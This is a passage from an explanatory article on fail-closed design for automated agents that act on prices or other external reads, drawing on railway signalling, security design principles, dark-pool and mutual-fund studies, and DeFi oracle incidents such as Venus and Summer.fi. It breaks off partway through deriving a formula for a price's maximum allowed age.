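# Fail-closed design for agents that read external data: why a stale or fallback price should halt action

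## What it means to fail closed on a bad read

An automated system fails closed if it refuses to act when it cannot trust the information that would justify the action. A system that acts anyway fails open. Trading programs, insulin pumps, railway signals and AI agents that call online tools all need one rule or the other, because the prices, measurements or messages they act on come from other equipment and sometimes arrive late, wrong or not at all.

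Suppose a program buys 1,000 dollars of an asset every morning. It requests the price, divides 1,000 by it to get the number of units, and orders that many. One morning the request gets no answer. The program then does one of four things, depending on which the programmer chose, probably months earlier and possibly without much thought.

The program can stop and buy nothing that day. It can retry, which often works, since many network faults pass within seconds, but if the fault lasts then the choice is only postponed. It can use the last price it received, say 50 dollars, and order 20 units; if the market has meanwhile moved to 80, the order costs 1,600 dollars. Or it can use a default that someone once typed into the code, perhaps to get a test to run. If that default is 1, the program orders 1,000 units, and at a market price of 50 the bill comes to 50,000 dollars. (A default of 0 is,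 oddly, safer in some programming languages. In Python the division raises an error and the program normally crashes before it orders anything. In JavaScript the result is infinity and the program carries on.)

An agent that stops on a bad read misses one day's purchase. If it uses the last price or a default price instead, its order looks like every other order, so the owner may first learn of the problem from the bank statement.

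### The path of a read

A read is a single fetch of a value from outside the system, and even a simple read has several stages. A source, such as a sensor or an exchange that publishes its latest trade, produces the value. Transport carries it, usually over a network. A cache along the way often keeps a recent copy, so that not every request for the same price has to reach the exchange. A parser turns the reply into a number in the units the program expects. The decision step uses that number (here, in the division), and the action is the order.

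Little of this history is left when the agent makes its decision. The division uses only the number, so a price of 50 that left the exchange one second ago gives the same result as a 50 from a cache that stopped updating on Friday. The decision step can't distinguish them unless the earlier stages pass along the value's age and origin.

A read can go bad in four ways:

1. Explicit error. The source replies with an error code, or the connection fails.
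2. Stale value. The price was right when the exchange produced it and is now too old for the decision it feeds.
3. Substituted value. Some stage could not get the price in the normal way and supplied another through a fallback, meaning a different and usually worse way of getting a value: yesterday's close, an average, a figure from a smaller market, a zero.
4. Well-formed but wrong value. The number is recent, comes from the usual source, has the right format, and is false. Perhaps the exchange switched from dollars to cents, or someone moved the market for a few seconds with one large trade.

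Only an explicit error reliably comes with a warning. If a source stops responding, the program detects the silence only if it set a timer beforehand. To catch a stale value, the program needs a timestamp attached to the price and a maximum allowed age. It can recognize a substituted value if the stage that made the substitution marked it; an unmarked substitution is a silent fallback. Nothing in the reply reveals that a well-formed value is wrong, so the program has to compare the number with something else, such as a second source or recent prices.

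*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis et al., 2004) separates content failures, where the delivered information is wrong, from timing failures, where it arrives too early or too late. It also classifies failures as "signaled" or "unsignaled", depending on whether a warning accompanies them. The detector that issues the warning can itself fail, by raising a false alarm or missing a real failure. Every check on a read can make both errors. For example, a tighter limit on price movements catches more wrong prices but also blocks more good trades.

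### Refusing the action, and where that leaves the system

The buying program fails closed if it sends no order when it lacks a price it can trust, and fails open if it sends one anyway, using the last price, the default or some other substitute. Both terms describe what happens to a particular action, so a program that fails closed need not shut down. It can still show its owner the account balance and try the price again in a minute.

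Refusing to act only helps if the system has a safe state, meaning a condition it can stay in without fresh data and without growing harm. Holding cash is close to a safe state for the buyer, because the owner may miss a good price but waiting itself makes nothing worse. A train standing at a red signal is also in a safe state. An aircraft has none until it lands, so its autopilot shouldn't simply stop when a speed sensor fails. Some financial systems are more like the aircraft, and halting them can do more damage than acting on an imperfect value.

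### The track circuit

Railways faced this problem with equipment much simpler than a computer. The American Railway Association's *The Invention of the Track Circuit* (1922) describes an automatic signal that William Robinson, an American engineer, installed at Kinzua, Pennsylvania, in 1870. In this first design, a passing wheel pressed a lever beside the track, which closed an electric circuit, and the current set the signal to danger. A second lever further along set it back to clear.

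Robinson then looked for faults in his own system and found three. If a train broke in two, the front half would press the second lever and show ALL CLEAR to the next train while the rear half was still on the line. A train that entered from a siding or from the far end pressed no lever. And if a wire broke or the battery died, the signal stayed at ALL CLEAR whatever was on the track. All three faults arose because the signal needed a working current to show danger, so it showed ALL CLEAR both when the track was empty and when no information reached it.

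Robinson's second design, patented in the United States on 20 August 1872, reversed this. He insulated a section of track from its neighbours and connected a battery across the two rails at one end and a relay (an electrically operated switch) across them at the other. Current runs down one rail, through the relay and back along the other, and while it flows the relay holds the signal at clear. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the rails and short-circuit the relay, which releases a counterweight that swings the signal to danger. A dead battery or a broken wire has the same effect. In a circular of September 1872, Robinson promised that battery failure "cannot possibly be productive of disastrous results to the train". The drawback is that trains have to stop whenever a battery runs flat.

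Most of this account comes from Robinson himself, because the Association's committee relied largely on a pamphlet he published in 1906. Its claims that everything worked perfectly from the first day therefore deserve some skepticism. His influence is easier to establish. Szacsvay (2023), in *Dr William Robinson's Enduring Contribution to Railway Safety and Productivity*, writes that the system, with minor early enhancements, became the basis for most signalling up to the present. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2023) still requires the principle for all control circuits that affect the safety of train operation, with one narrow exception. It defines the principle as a normally energized circuit whose interruption puts the controlled function in its "most restrictive condition". *Signal control circuits; requirements*, a rule first issued in 1968 and still in force in February 2026, applies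 the principle to signals in particular.

The same regulations apply the idea to software. In one approved design for computer-based train control, the system performs each critical function in two different ways. It may give a permissive output, such as a clear signal, only if the results agree and its self-checks find no fault. Otherwise the output defaults to a "known safe state".

The track circuit handles missing information well but is weaker against false information, because a stray current that reached the relay could hold the signal at clear with a train on the line. Signal engineers call this hazard foreign current, and the regulations limit leakage in many control circuits for a similar reason. In the terms used above, a stray current is a well-formed but wrong value, and the closed circuit alone does not stop it.

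It is always safe to assume that a signal reads danger, but no stand-in price is safe for every use. If the price is too low, the buying program orders too many units; if it is too high, a program that sells to raise a fixed sum sells too few units and falls short. The equivalent of a red signal must therefore be to place no order, rather than to fill in a conservative-looking price.

### Permission in place of exclusion

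Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, two computer scientists at MIT, gave the idea its best-known form in computing in a 1975 tutorial on protecting stored information from unauthorized use. One of their eight design principles, "fail-safe defaults", is to base access decisions "on permission rather than exclusion." They credit it to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. Under this principle, a user starts with no access to a file and gets access only when there is a reason to grant it. The alternative is to give access to everyone except those excluded by a rule.

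Saltzer and Schroeder give two arguments for refusing access by default. First, the designers of a large system will not think carefully about every object, and refusal is the safer default for the ones they overlook. Second, mistakes are easier to notice when access requires explicit permission. A bug in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse someone who should get in, and that person complains, whereas a bug in a mechanism that excludes people tends to admit someone who should stay out, which may never be noticed in normal use.

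Both arguments carry over to data, though Saltzer and Schroeder, who set reliability aside as a separate subject, did not apply them that way. Here the action needs protecting, and a valid read gives permission for it. Suppose one version of the buying program buys unless the price is missing, while a second buys only if a price is present, its timestamp is within the maximum age, and it came from the expected source by the normal route. The first version stops only on an explicit error, because a missing price is the only fault its author thought of. The second also stops on a stale price, a price marked as a substitute, or a reply that has lost its timestamp for an unforeseen reason. If the second version is too strict, the owner finds out quickly because the purchases stop.

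Failing closed protects an agent only from the errors its conditions check for. An agent that acts only when a price is recent and comes from the expected source will still act on a wrong price that meets both conditions.

Another of the eight principles, "complete mediation", requires the system to check every access for authority. Designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. A cached price carries the same risk, because a price that was good enough to act on at nine o'clock may be wrong by noon.

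Saltzer and Schroeder say their principles are warnings, not absolute rules. One reason to apply this one with care is denial of use, the last of three kinds of security violation their paper lists, in which an intruder prevents legitimate users from getting at their information. If a program halts on every bad read, anyone who can interfere with its reads can stop it from serving its users.

The principle has recently become more prominent in mainstream software security. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes a well-known list of the main security risks in web applications, included an error-handling category in its 2025 edition, listed in MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* as "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions". According to *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten*, a summary by the security-training company Secure Code Warrior, a system that hits an error partway through a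 financial transaction should fail closed by undoing the whole transaction and starting again. The one-step buyer has no earlier steps to undo, but when an action has several steps, refusing the next one can leave the action half-finished, so failing closed also means undoing the steps already taken.

### A confusing vocabulary

Engineers use half a dozen "fail" words, and not always in the same way. The table follows the definitions in the *Glossary* of Saltzer and Kaashoek's computer systems textbook (2009), and the examples apply them to the buying program.

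| Term | What the design does on a fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-fast | Reports that its output may be incorrect | The price reader returns an error along with, or in place of, a number |
| Fail-stop | Stops as soon as possible | The price reader goes quiet, and the buyer needs a timer to find out |
| Fail-safe | Forces a bad value to one known to allow safe operation | The order quantity becomes zero |
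| Fail-secure | Guarantees that the fault allows no unauthorized access to protected information | If the login service is down, nobody can open the account |
| Fail-soft | Loses speed or some functions in a predictable way | The program goes on showing balances but does not buy |

Other authors define these terms differently. Avizienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, whatever the mechanism. They use "silent failure" to mean that no output arrives at all. In writing about software agents, the phrase more often means a response that reports success but is wrong or does not answer the request, which is what it means from here on.

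"Open" and "closed" describe whether an action goes ahead after a failure, while "safe" describes the outcome. An electric lock on a fire door should release when the power fails so that people can get out, which means it fails safe by failing open. A vault lock should stay locked in the same power cut, so it fails safe by failing closed. Which one is safe depends on what is behind the door. The terms are also confusing when applied to the track circuit, because an electrical circuit is called closed when current flows. Robinson's circuit is closed when it is healthy, and a break that opens it causes the line to be closed to trains.

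### How a lending protocol uses a price

Many of the best-documented bad reads come from lending protocols, which are blockchain programs that take deposits from some users and lend them to others. The program cannot check borrowers' income or take them to court, so it requires collateral worth more than the loan. Suppose a borrower locks up 10 tokens at $200 each and borrows $1,500 against them. The protocol relies on an oracle to value the tokens. An oracle is a service that delivers outside data, usually prices, to blockchain programs.

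If the protocol caps debt at 80 percent of the collateral's value, this loan exceeds the cap when the oracle reports a price below 187.50. Anyone may then force a sale of the collateral, called a liquidation, in which the liquidator repays some or all of the debt and receives tokens at a discount as a reward. The cap is set below 100 percent so that liquidation can happen while the collateral still covers the loan. If the price drops to 140 before anyone acts, the tokens are worth 1,400 dollars against a debt of 1,500. The borrower then has no financial reason to repay, and depositors bear the 100-dollar shortfall, called bad debt, unless the protocol has reserves to cover it.

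The oracle's price therefore controls both liquidations and new loans. A price that is too low triggers the sale of collateral from borrowers who did nothing wrong, and one that is too high lets a borrower take out more than the collateral is worth and never repay it. When the price is missing, the protocol loses little by refusing new loans. Refusing liquidations is riskier, because the market may keep falling while the protocol waits.

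## How a bad price turns into a large loss

Whatever price the morning buying program divides its budget by, each unit it receives is worth the true price. The value of what it buys is therefore:

exposure = budget × (true price / reported price)

If the reported price is 10 percent too low, the program buys 11 percent too much, which most owners would survive. A leftover default can do far more damage because it is unrelated to the market price. With a default of $1 and a true price of $2,200, the program buys 2,200 times the intended amount, or $2.2 million of the asset on a budget of $1,000.

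A reported price that is too high can at worst shrink the order to nothing, but the order grows without limit as the reported price falls towards zero.

A program that places an oversized order still pays the market price for each unit, so at first it owns something worth roughly what it paid. If buying and selling back costs 0.5 percent in fees and price movement, undoing the $2.2 million order costs $11,000. If the market drops 5 percent before the owner notices, the owner loses another $110,000. An exchange will normally reject an order that the account can't pay for, so the accounts most at risk are those that can borrow or that hold a lot of other money.

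Losses are more direct when the reported price also sets the terms of the deal. If a lending protocol values collateral at the reported price, or a fund sells its own shares at one, the other party can profit from the error at the protocol's or fund's expense. In the earlier lending example, where loans are capped at 80 percent of the collateral's reported value, a borrower can profit by never repaying once the reported price is more than 25 percent above the true price.

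### How far an old price drifts

The error in a stale price is usually much smaller than the error in a leftover default, and a simple model gives its typical size. Suppose the price follows a random walk, meaning that each minute's percentage change is independent of the changes before it. The variances of independent changes add up, so twice the time gives twice the variance. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which means it grows with the square root of time:

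typical error = annual volatility × √(age in years)

Volatility here is the standard deviation of the price change over a year. At 70 percent volatility, which is high for a share but ordinary for a cryptocurrency, a price that is one minute old has a typical error of about 0.1 percent. The error is 0.75 percent after an hour (70 divided by the square root of 8,760, the number of hours in a year) and 3.7 percent after 24 hours. Because the error grows with the square root of the price's age, halving it requires a price a quarter as old, which is a useful starting point for choosing a maximum age.

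A random walk with small steps is only a starting point for estimating the error in an old price, because real prices jump, for example when an exchange fails or a company reports fraud. Very large errors are therefore much more common than the model predicts.

The model also leaves out the fact that a price's age is often related to what the market is doing. Heavy trading moves prices and slows the systems that report them. A price is therefore more likely to be late during a crash than in a calm market, and its lateness is some evidence that the market has moved. The 70 percent figure is an average over calm and volatile periods, but stale reads will come disproportionately from the volatile ones.

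### Why the errors don't average out

Under the random walk, an old price is as likely to be too high as too low. The gains and losses of a system using old prices therefore cancel out over time if the people on the other side trade for reasons unrelated to the error, but not if they can see the current price and choose whether to trade.

Suppose an agent leaves a standing offer to sell at the last price it received, which is now an hour old. If the market price has fallen since, nobody buys, because the asset is cheaper elsewhere. If it has risen, someone buys at once and resells at the higher price. The agent therefore loses money when its price is too low but gains nothing when it is too high, a problem economists call adverse selection.

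With a standard deviation of 0.75 percent and a bell-shaped distribution, the average size of the error is about 0.6 percent. Half the time the error favours the agent and no trade happens. The agent loses 0.6 percent on average the other half of the time, so its average loss is 0.3 percent per hour-long interval (exactly, the standard deviation divided by √(2π)). An agent that renewed the offer every hour, always with an hour-old price, would lose about 7 percent of the offered amount per day. Also offering to buy at the old price would double this loss, because the agent would then lose whichever way the price moved.

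These numbers are for a fast trader who is always watching and has no costs. The agent can also protect itself by asking for more than the last known price. With a margin of 0.75 percent, the average loss to informed traders drops to about 0.06 percent, because they now trade only when the price error exceeds the margin. But ordinary customers must overpay by the same margin, and many will refuse.

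### Stale prices in dark pools

A dark pool is a trading venue that hides its orders, so it has no visible prices of its own. It usually matches buyers and sellers at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices on a public exchange, which it gets from a data feed. If those prices change and the feed has not yet delivered the update, the pool trades at a stale price.

In *Asymmetries in Dark Pool Reference Prices*, a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Aquilina, Foley and colleagues (2016) measured how often dark pool trades used stale prices. They randomly sampled 114 large and mid-sized British shares over five separate weeks between January 2014 and June 2015. For each dark trade, they looked for the most recent London Stock Exchange midpoint that matched the trade's price. They counted the trade as stale if that midpoint was at least two milliseconds old and the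 exchange had since published a different price.

By this test, 3.54 percent of midpoint trades were stale, and 90 percent of the stale prices were no more than 6 milliseconds old. If both traders were equally slow, each would be on the winning side half the time. High-frequency traders, firms that trade their own money with very fast computers, were on the winning side 96 percent of the time. Traders who had no servers near the exchange lost on 91 percent of their stale trades.

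The share of stale trades rose from 3.36 percent in 2014 to 4.05 percent in June 2015, and the oldest prices got much older. Aquilina and colleagues attribute the rise to volatility and the number of order messages. When messages surge, they exceed the network's capacity and queue, which can multiply the delay. This is direct evidence that feeds fall behind in busy markets, though the delays are measured in milliseconds.

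The cost was small, averaging 1.73 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade, or about £453,000 a year in the pools with good data. Scaling the annual figure up to all British dark venues gave £4.2 million, which the researchers call economically insignificant beside the £4.9 billion traded on the London exchange each day. The scaling assumes that prices in other pools were equally stale, but some pools tolerated prices up to a second old. The cost estimate also assumes that each trade would have happened anyway at the correct price, which is doubtful if the stale price attracted the buyer.

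A later extension of the study, *Sharks in the dark* (Aquilina, Foley and colleagues, 2023), tested that last point. It found that incoming orders from high-frequency traders triggered 83 percent of the stale trades, so most of the trades were not accidents of timing. It also estimated a higher average cost, 2.4 basis points. Ordinary exchanges have the same problem with orders that their owners are too slow to update. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill) found that traders raced to exploit such orders about once a minute in each FTSE 100 share, and that these races made up about 20 percent of trading volume.

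Some dark pools respond by failing closed. The exchange-owned pool Turquoise suspends trading when its price feed is stale, and Goldman Sachs's American pool automatically stops matching orders in a share if the delay passes a threshold. Others keep trading but make the delay harder to exploit. The American venue IEX holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds without slowing its own price feed, which gives the pool time to update first. The 2023 study found that matching orders at random moments, or in frequent batches, also reduced the losses, because a fast trader can no longer choose the moment when the price is wrong.

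### Mutual funds that sold yesterday's prices

American mutual funds offered the same opportunity on a scale of hours. A fund sells and redeems its shares once a day, at 4 p.m. New York time, at a price called net asset value. In the 1990s, funds usually calculated this from each holding's last traded price. For a fund of Asian shares, those prices were at least 13 hours old.

Suppose American shares rise sharply during the day, so that Tokyo will probably open higher. A fund's Japanese holdings are now worth $102 million, but the fund still values them at $100 million, using Tokyo's last closing prices. It has a million shares outstanding, so a trader can buy 100,000 shares at $100 each just before 4 p.m., investing $10 million. The next day the fund holds $112 million against 1.1 million shares, or $101.82 a share. The trader makes about $182,000 overnight. The other shareholders lose the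 same amount, because their shares would have been worth $102 each without the trader's purchase.

Researchers had known for decades that returns computed from closing prices look predictable, but had dismissed this as an illusion because nobody could buy a share at an old price. The attempt to buy would bring the price up to date. A stale price is harmless when it is only displayed, but *Predictable Changes in NAV* (Chalmers, Edelen and Kadlec, 2000) points out that mutual funds made the predictable returns obtainable by committing to trade at stale prices.

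They tested this on 943 funds between February 1998 and March 2000, using only information available to traders at 3:55 p.m., five minutes before most funds stopped taking orders. American stock-index futures explained about 11 percent of the variation in the next day's returns of foreign equity funds. A trader who bought foreign equity funds only on the most promising 5 percent of days would have earned an average of 0.87 percent above the market in a single day. The figure was 0.84 percent for domestic funds that held small, market-sensitive companies, because many small shares had not traded for hours before the close.

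Zitzewitz (2003), in *Who Cares About Shareholders?*, estimated that investors could earn 35 to 70 percent a year by repeating such trades in international funds. Long-term holders of those funds lost 0.56 percent of their investment a year in 1998–99 and 1.14 percent in 2001, or $114 on a holding of $10,000. Another study of the same period, *Stale Prices and Strategies for Trading Mutual Funds*, found that buy-and-hold investors' losses matched the traders' gains.

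Halting would have been a poor remedy because Tokyo is always closed at 4 p.m. in New York, so a fund that refused to trade on stale prices would never have redeemed any shares. Funds can instead estimate what their holdings are worth now, which is called fair-value pricing. If index futures have risen 2 percent since Tokyo closed, and the fund's holdings usually move half as much as the futures, the fund can mark them up 1 percent. Chalmers and colleagues simulated an adjustment for late trading in a domestic small-company fund and removed much of the predictability.

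The estimate will still be wrong, sometimes by a lot. But if traders can't predict the direction of the remaining error, they can't choose trades that exploit it, and gains and losses roughly cancel. The estimate depends on having a current price that moves with the missing one. It also differs from a silent fallback because the fund uses it knowingly.

Most funds were slow to adopt the remedy. According to *Who Cares About Shareholders?*, the vast majority chose measures that were only partly effective, despite pressure from the Securities and Exchange Commission. Funds with higher fees and more insiders on their boards tended to do less. Zitzewitz suggests that managers had little incentive to act because the losses fell on the funds' shareholders.

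### LUNA at Venus and Blizz

In May 2022 the cryptocurrency LUNA lost almost all its value within days. Venus, a lending protocol, accepted LUNA as collateral and took LUNA's price from Chainlink, which operates a widely used oracle.

The Venus Protocol team published its account a day after the loss. At about 09:20 UTC on 12 May, LUNA's price reached a floor built into Chainlink's feed, and Chainlink suspended the feed at $0.107. LUNA kept falling on the market, but Venus kept accepting it at the last reported price. Four hours later, when LUNA traded at about $0.01, the team noticed the gap and found accounts that had deposited large amounts of LUNA. They paused the whole protocol at about 15:15, nearly six hours after the feed stopped.

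By then each token bought for 1 cent counted as almost 11 cents of collateral, so a borrower would profit by defaulting on any loan above about 9 percent of the collateral's reported value. If the lending cap had been 50 percent, each token would have supported a loan of more than 5 cents.

The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol* (2022) gives an early estimate of the loss. A day later, Venus put it at about $14.2 million. The team said it would cover the shortfall over time from a $15 million reserve fund.

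Blizz Finance, a smaller lender on another blockchain, lost everything when attackers took about $8.3 million. The team could not react in time because of a timelock, a built-in delay on changes to the protocol, according to *Blizz Finance, Venus Protocol* on Rekt, a site that covers cryptocurrency exploits. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Unexpected oracle data in the wake of Terra blockchain halt* quotes the team as saying it had "no treasury or development fund" and reports that it had no plan to resume.

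Under the random-walk formula, a four-hour-old price should be off by about 1.5 percent at 70 percent volatility, but LUNA had fallen by about 91 percent. Even ten times that volatility, to allow for an unusual week, gives only 15 percent. The fall in price also stopped the feed, so the reported price froze just as it was becoming most misleading.

Both lenders blamed Chainlink for suspending the feed. Chainlink explained its automatic circuit breaker and described how other protocols had protected themselves. Rekt argues that Chainlink should have changed the floor once it was clear that LUNA would not recover. Both complaints have some merit, but the lenders could have protected themselves without any change at Chainlink. Chainlink failed closed by stopping the feed, but the last price stayed available and the lenders' programs treated it as current, so the system as a whole failed open.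 If the feed's timestamp stopped along with its price, rejecting prices more than an hour old would have blocked new loans against LUNA from 10:20, three hours before anyone at Venus noticed.

To fix the problem, the Venus team planned to monitor price feeds for missing updates and large discrepancies, switch to a second feed when one failed, and pause the affected market if no second feed was available. On the day of the incident, the fastest action they could take was to pause every market at once.

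### An outdated valuation at Summer.fi

The loss at Summer.fi in July 2026 shows that a price can be stale even when it has just been read. Summer.fi ran vaults, which pool customers' dollar-pegged tokens, spread them over several investments and issue shares. The share price is the total value of the investments divided by the number of shares. One of the investments was in Silo's Varlamore USDC Growth, an outside vault that suffered bad debts after the company Stream Finance collapsed in November 2025. Nobody marked down the Silo shares, so Summer.fi's vault still counted them at close to full value.

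Summer.fi had started to leave that investment. According to Rekt's *Summer Finance* (2026), the investment's deposit limit went to zero on 30 October 2025, but no public record shows anyone completing the removal. The investment stayed in the share price for about eight months, whereas another troubled investment was removed 17 days after its limit went to zero.

The most detailed public reconstruction is halaprix (2026), in *Summer.fi USDC Vault Exploit*, which replays the attack transaction step by step. Months beforehand, the attacker spent about $40,000 to acquire Silo shares at their depressed market price. On 6 July the attacker borrowed $66.4 million through flash loans, which the borrower takes out and repays within one blockchain transaction. The main part of the attack then went as follows:

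1. The attacker deposited $64.8 million in the vault and received shares at $1.0665 each.
2. The attacker gave the cheap Silo shares to the vault. The vault counted them at nearly full value, and its share price rose to $1.1677.
3. The attacker redeemed almost all the new shares for $71.0 million, which came from the vault's good investments and from the deposit itself.

The price rose by 10 cents on more than 60 million shares, so $40,000 of Silo shares had added over $6 million to the vault's stated assets. The attacker made about $6.02 million after a further step through a connected vault. The other depositors bore the loss, as they did in the mutual funds, but this attacker could make the mispricing worse by adding more of the overvalued asset. Flash loans also meant that the attacker needed little money of their own.

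A maximum age on the read would not have helped, because the vault looked up the value of the Silo shares at the moment of the transaction and the reply was at most seconds old. But that value rested on an outdated assumption that the loans held by Silo were still good. Comparing it with the price at which Silo shares traded would have exposed the problem months earlier.

Commentators disagree about the right defence. BlockSec (2026), a security firm, describes the incident as a general danger for systems that add up values from outside sources without checking that each source is still healthy. halaprix defends the accounting and blames the unfinished removal. On this view, leaving every capped investment out of the share price would hurt honest holders, because some of those investments are sound and only need time to unwind. That is a fair objection to a blanket rule, but a vault could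 still stop taking deposits and paying redemptions while it established what a doubtful holding was worth. The drawback is that customers could not have withdrawn in the meantime.

Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Summer Finance exploited for $6 million, shuts down* reports that Summer.fi decided to wind down, partly because much of the team's own capital was in the affected vaults.

### When the risk is worth taking

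Whether to act on a doubtful price depends on four quantities:

- q is the probability that the read is bad.
- G is the gain from acting on a good read.
- L is the loss from acting on a bad one.
- H is the cost of halting, meaning any harm from standing still beyond the missed gain.

Acting earns G with probability 1 − q and loses L with probability q, for an average of (1 − q)G − qL. Halting costs H. Acting is better when (1 − q)G − qL is greater than −H, and rearranging gives:

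act only if q < (G + H) / (G + L)

Suppose a good trade earns $200, a bad one loses $50,000 and halting costs nothing. The agent should halt unless the chance that the price is wrong is below 200 / 50,200, or about 0.4 percent. If a hard cap on order size reduced the worst loss to $1,000, that limit would rise to about 17 percent, and the agent could act on much weaker evidence.

The rule leads to very different decisions in the cases above. In the British dark pools, about 4 percent of trades were stale, and each cost around 2.4 basis points. If halting costs nothing, trading is worthwhile when a normal trade gains the user more than 0.1 basis points, so users were probably right to carry on. Venus could have earned only some interest from a few more hours of lending against LUNA. If that interest had been $10,000, against the actual loss of $14.2 million, continuing would have been worthwhile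 only if the chance of a bad price was below 0.07 percent. The chance is far higher than that when a feed has gone silent during a crash.

Adverse selection makes q easy to underestimate. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of an agent's offers carries a badly stale price. Fast traders accept all of those, while ordinary customers accept 1 in 20 of the good ones. Out of 100,000 offers, 100 stale ones and 4,995 good ones lead to trades, so about 2 percent of the trades are bad. An agent with a limit of 0.4 percent would look safe if its owner counted offers, but it would lose money on its trades.

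The rule compares averages, which is reasonable when the owner can absorb a loss and make up for it later. It is too permissive when a single bad read can end the business, as happened to Blizz and Summer.fi. If H is as large as L, the limit reaches 100 percent, and under the rule the system should use even a price known to be bad, because stopping would do at least as much harm.

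## How to check a read before using it

A program deciding whether to act can check its price for signs of trouble, such as an old timestamp or a gap between two sources. It can't observe q, the chance that the price is bad, but each check the price passes lowers q. Which checks the program can run depends on the data that arrives with the price.

### What the reply contains

If a function returns only a number, it must return one even when it has no price, and the caller can't tell that number from a real price.

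Compound, a lending protocol whose second version many other projects copied, uses a price of zero to mean that no valid price is available. According to Bloqarl (2026), in *Why Compound V2's Oracle Returns Zero (and That's a Security Feature)*, the code that approves loans, withdrawals and liquidations checks for a zero and, if it finds one, returns an error that cancels the transaction. Activity in that market stops and existing positions stay frozen, while other markets continue to operate.

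Returning zero to mean "no price" works only if both the price source and the code that reads it follow that convention. OpenZeppelin (2020), a security firm, audited a new price source for Compound and found that it cancelled the transaction when it had no price, although the interface specified a return value of zero. That could cause unexpected errors but no loss. It is worse for the reading code to treat the zero as a real price. Zellic, another security firm, found this mistake in the lending protocol Palmy (*The fallback oracle returns zero price when no price information is provided*). Palmy queried a second oracle whenever the first had no price. If the second had none either, it returned zero, and Palmy's code passed the zero on as a price. Collateral priced at zero appears worthless, which can trigger liquidation, and a loan of an asset priced at zero appears to need no collateral.

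A separate flag avoids giving one number two meanings. MakerDAO, which issues a dollar-pegged token against collateral, gives its other programs two ways to fetch the same price. According to MakerDAO's *Oracle Security Module (OSM)*, `peek()` returns the price with a true-or-false flag for validity, while `read()` returns the price alone and cancels the transaction if there is no valid one. A programmer who calls `peek()` can forget to check the flag, a risk that `read()` avoids. But in both cases "valid" means only that someone set the value, so if updates stop, `peek()` keeps returning the last price with a flag of true.

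Chainlink's main function, `latestRoundData()`, returns five values, including the price (`answer`) and the time of the last update (`updatedAt`). It doesn't reject old prices, so the caller has to check `updatedAt` before using the price. Chainlink's *Data Feeds API Reference* marks another of the five values, `answeredInRound`, as deprecated, so older code that relies on it to test freshness needs changing.

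Pyth, another oracle service, builds the age check into `getPriceNoOlderThan()`. The caller must specify a maximum age, and the call fails if the price is older. According to source code quoted in a thread on Pyth's developer forum, *How to prove a priceUpdate is the latest available?*, the function calls `getPriceUnsafe()`, which returns the last price regardless of age, and adds a single time comparison. Pyth tells developers to always use the checked version. A programmer can still call `getPriceUnsafe()` directly, but a reviewer will see "unsafe" in the code.

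OPC UA, a standard for exchanging data between industrial machines, attaches a status code to each value, and the first part of the code grades the value as good, uncertain or bad. The OPC Foundation, which maintains the standard, requires a receiving program to check the code before using the value, take care with uncertain values and never use bad ones. A server must send an empty value with a bad grade, so a program that skips the check still has no number to use.

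Below the three grades are more specific codes, which OPC Foundation's *Data Access status codes* defines. Two have names that are easy to misread:

- `Uncertain_NoCommunicationLastUsable` means that the server has lost contact with the source and is sending the last good value. The timestamp from the server then gives the last time it checked the connection, so it can be a second old when the value is a day old.
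- `Uncertain_LastUsableValue` means that whatever used to update the value has stopped doing so, for instance because someone removed a link between two variables. The standard says explicitly that this code does not mark stale data, which the receiving program has to detect from the timestamps.

The grade alone can also mislead. A value typed in by hand may carry the code `Uncertain_SubstituteValue` or `Good_LocalOverride`, and a program that reads only the grade will accept the second.

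Designers also have to choose what to assume when the status is missing. Cognite's *Status codes* describes an industrial data service that treats a data point without a code as good. This suits old data recorded before anyone used codes, but it reverses Saltzer and Schroeder's rule, because a doubtful value counts as good once any stage loses its code.

The safest design is for a read to return either a price with its unit, source and time, or a refusal with a reason and no number. In a language that checks types before a program runs, code that divides by the result without first testing whether it is a price will not compile.

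### Error status and the right timestamp

The first check is whether the request returned an error code, an empty reply or nothing within the time limit. Such failures often have simple causes. For example, Pyth's price server has required an access key with every request since 26 August 2026, so a program that hasn't been updated to send one will get no prices. This check reliably detects failed requests but no other problems.

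The next check is the price's age, and the difficulty is choosing which timestamp to count from. The fetch time is useless, because a price fetched now may be a week old. Timestamps added by intermediate stages can mislead in the same way. Zellic's *Possible usage of stale price information* describes an earlier system that relayed Pyth's prices to other blockchains and stamped each message with the time of relay. Checking this timestamp showed only that messages were still being relayed, and the price inside could be old. Zellic rated the problem as critical after talking to the Pyth team.

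In a real reply included in the forum thread about `getPriceNoOlderThan()`, a proof of the price became available four hours after the price was published. The publication time was 20:00:19 UTC on 29 September 2025, 19 seconds after the New York stock exchanges closed.

A price may be older than its timestamp, even when the timestamp looks reasonable. Chainlink's `updatedAt` is the time of the block that recorded the update, according to Ackee, a firm that audits blockchain programs. An age calculated from it leaves out the time the price took to travel from the exchanges to the blockchain.

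A staleness check also depends on the timestamp's units. One Pyth product gives times in microseconds, while Ethereum-style blockchains use seconds, and Pyth's *Best Practices* warns developers to convert before comparing. Suppose a program accepts a price if its timestamp plus 60 is greater than the current time in seconds. If the timestamp is in microseconds, the sum is about a million times too large, and the program never rejects a price as stale. An error that makes prices look too old is easier to notice. Zellic's *Api3Aggregator returns a duration for the updatedAt field* describes code that returned a length of time where callers expected a date. A program that read 30 seconds as a date would get 30 seconds past midnight on 1 January 1970 and reject the price as more than fifty years old.

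A simple defence against many such mistakes is to reject timestamps from the future as well as old ones, allowing a few seconds for clocks that disagree.

### Choosing a maximum age

The random-walk formula for the error in an old price also gives a maximum age. The programmer first decides how large an error the action can tolerate. The typical error must then stay small enough that even an unusually large one, k times the typical size, is within the tolerance:

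k × annual volatility × √(age in years) ≤ tolerated error

Dividing by k times the volatility and squaring both sides gives:

maximum age in years = (tolerated error / (k × annual volatility))²

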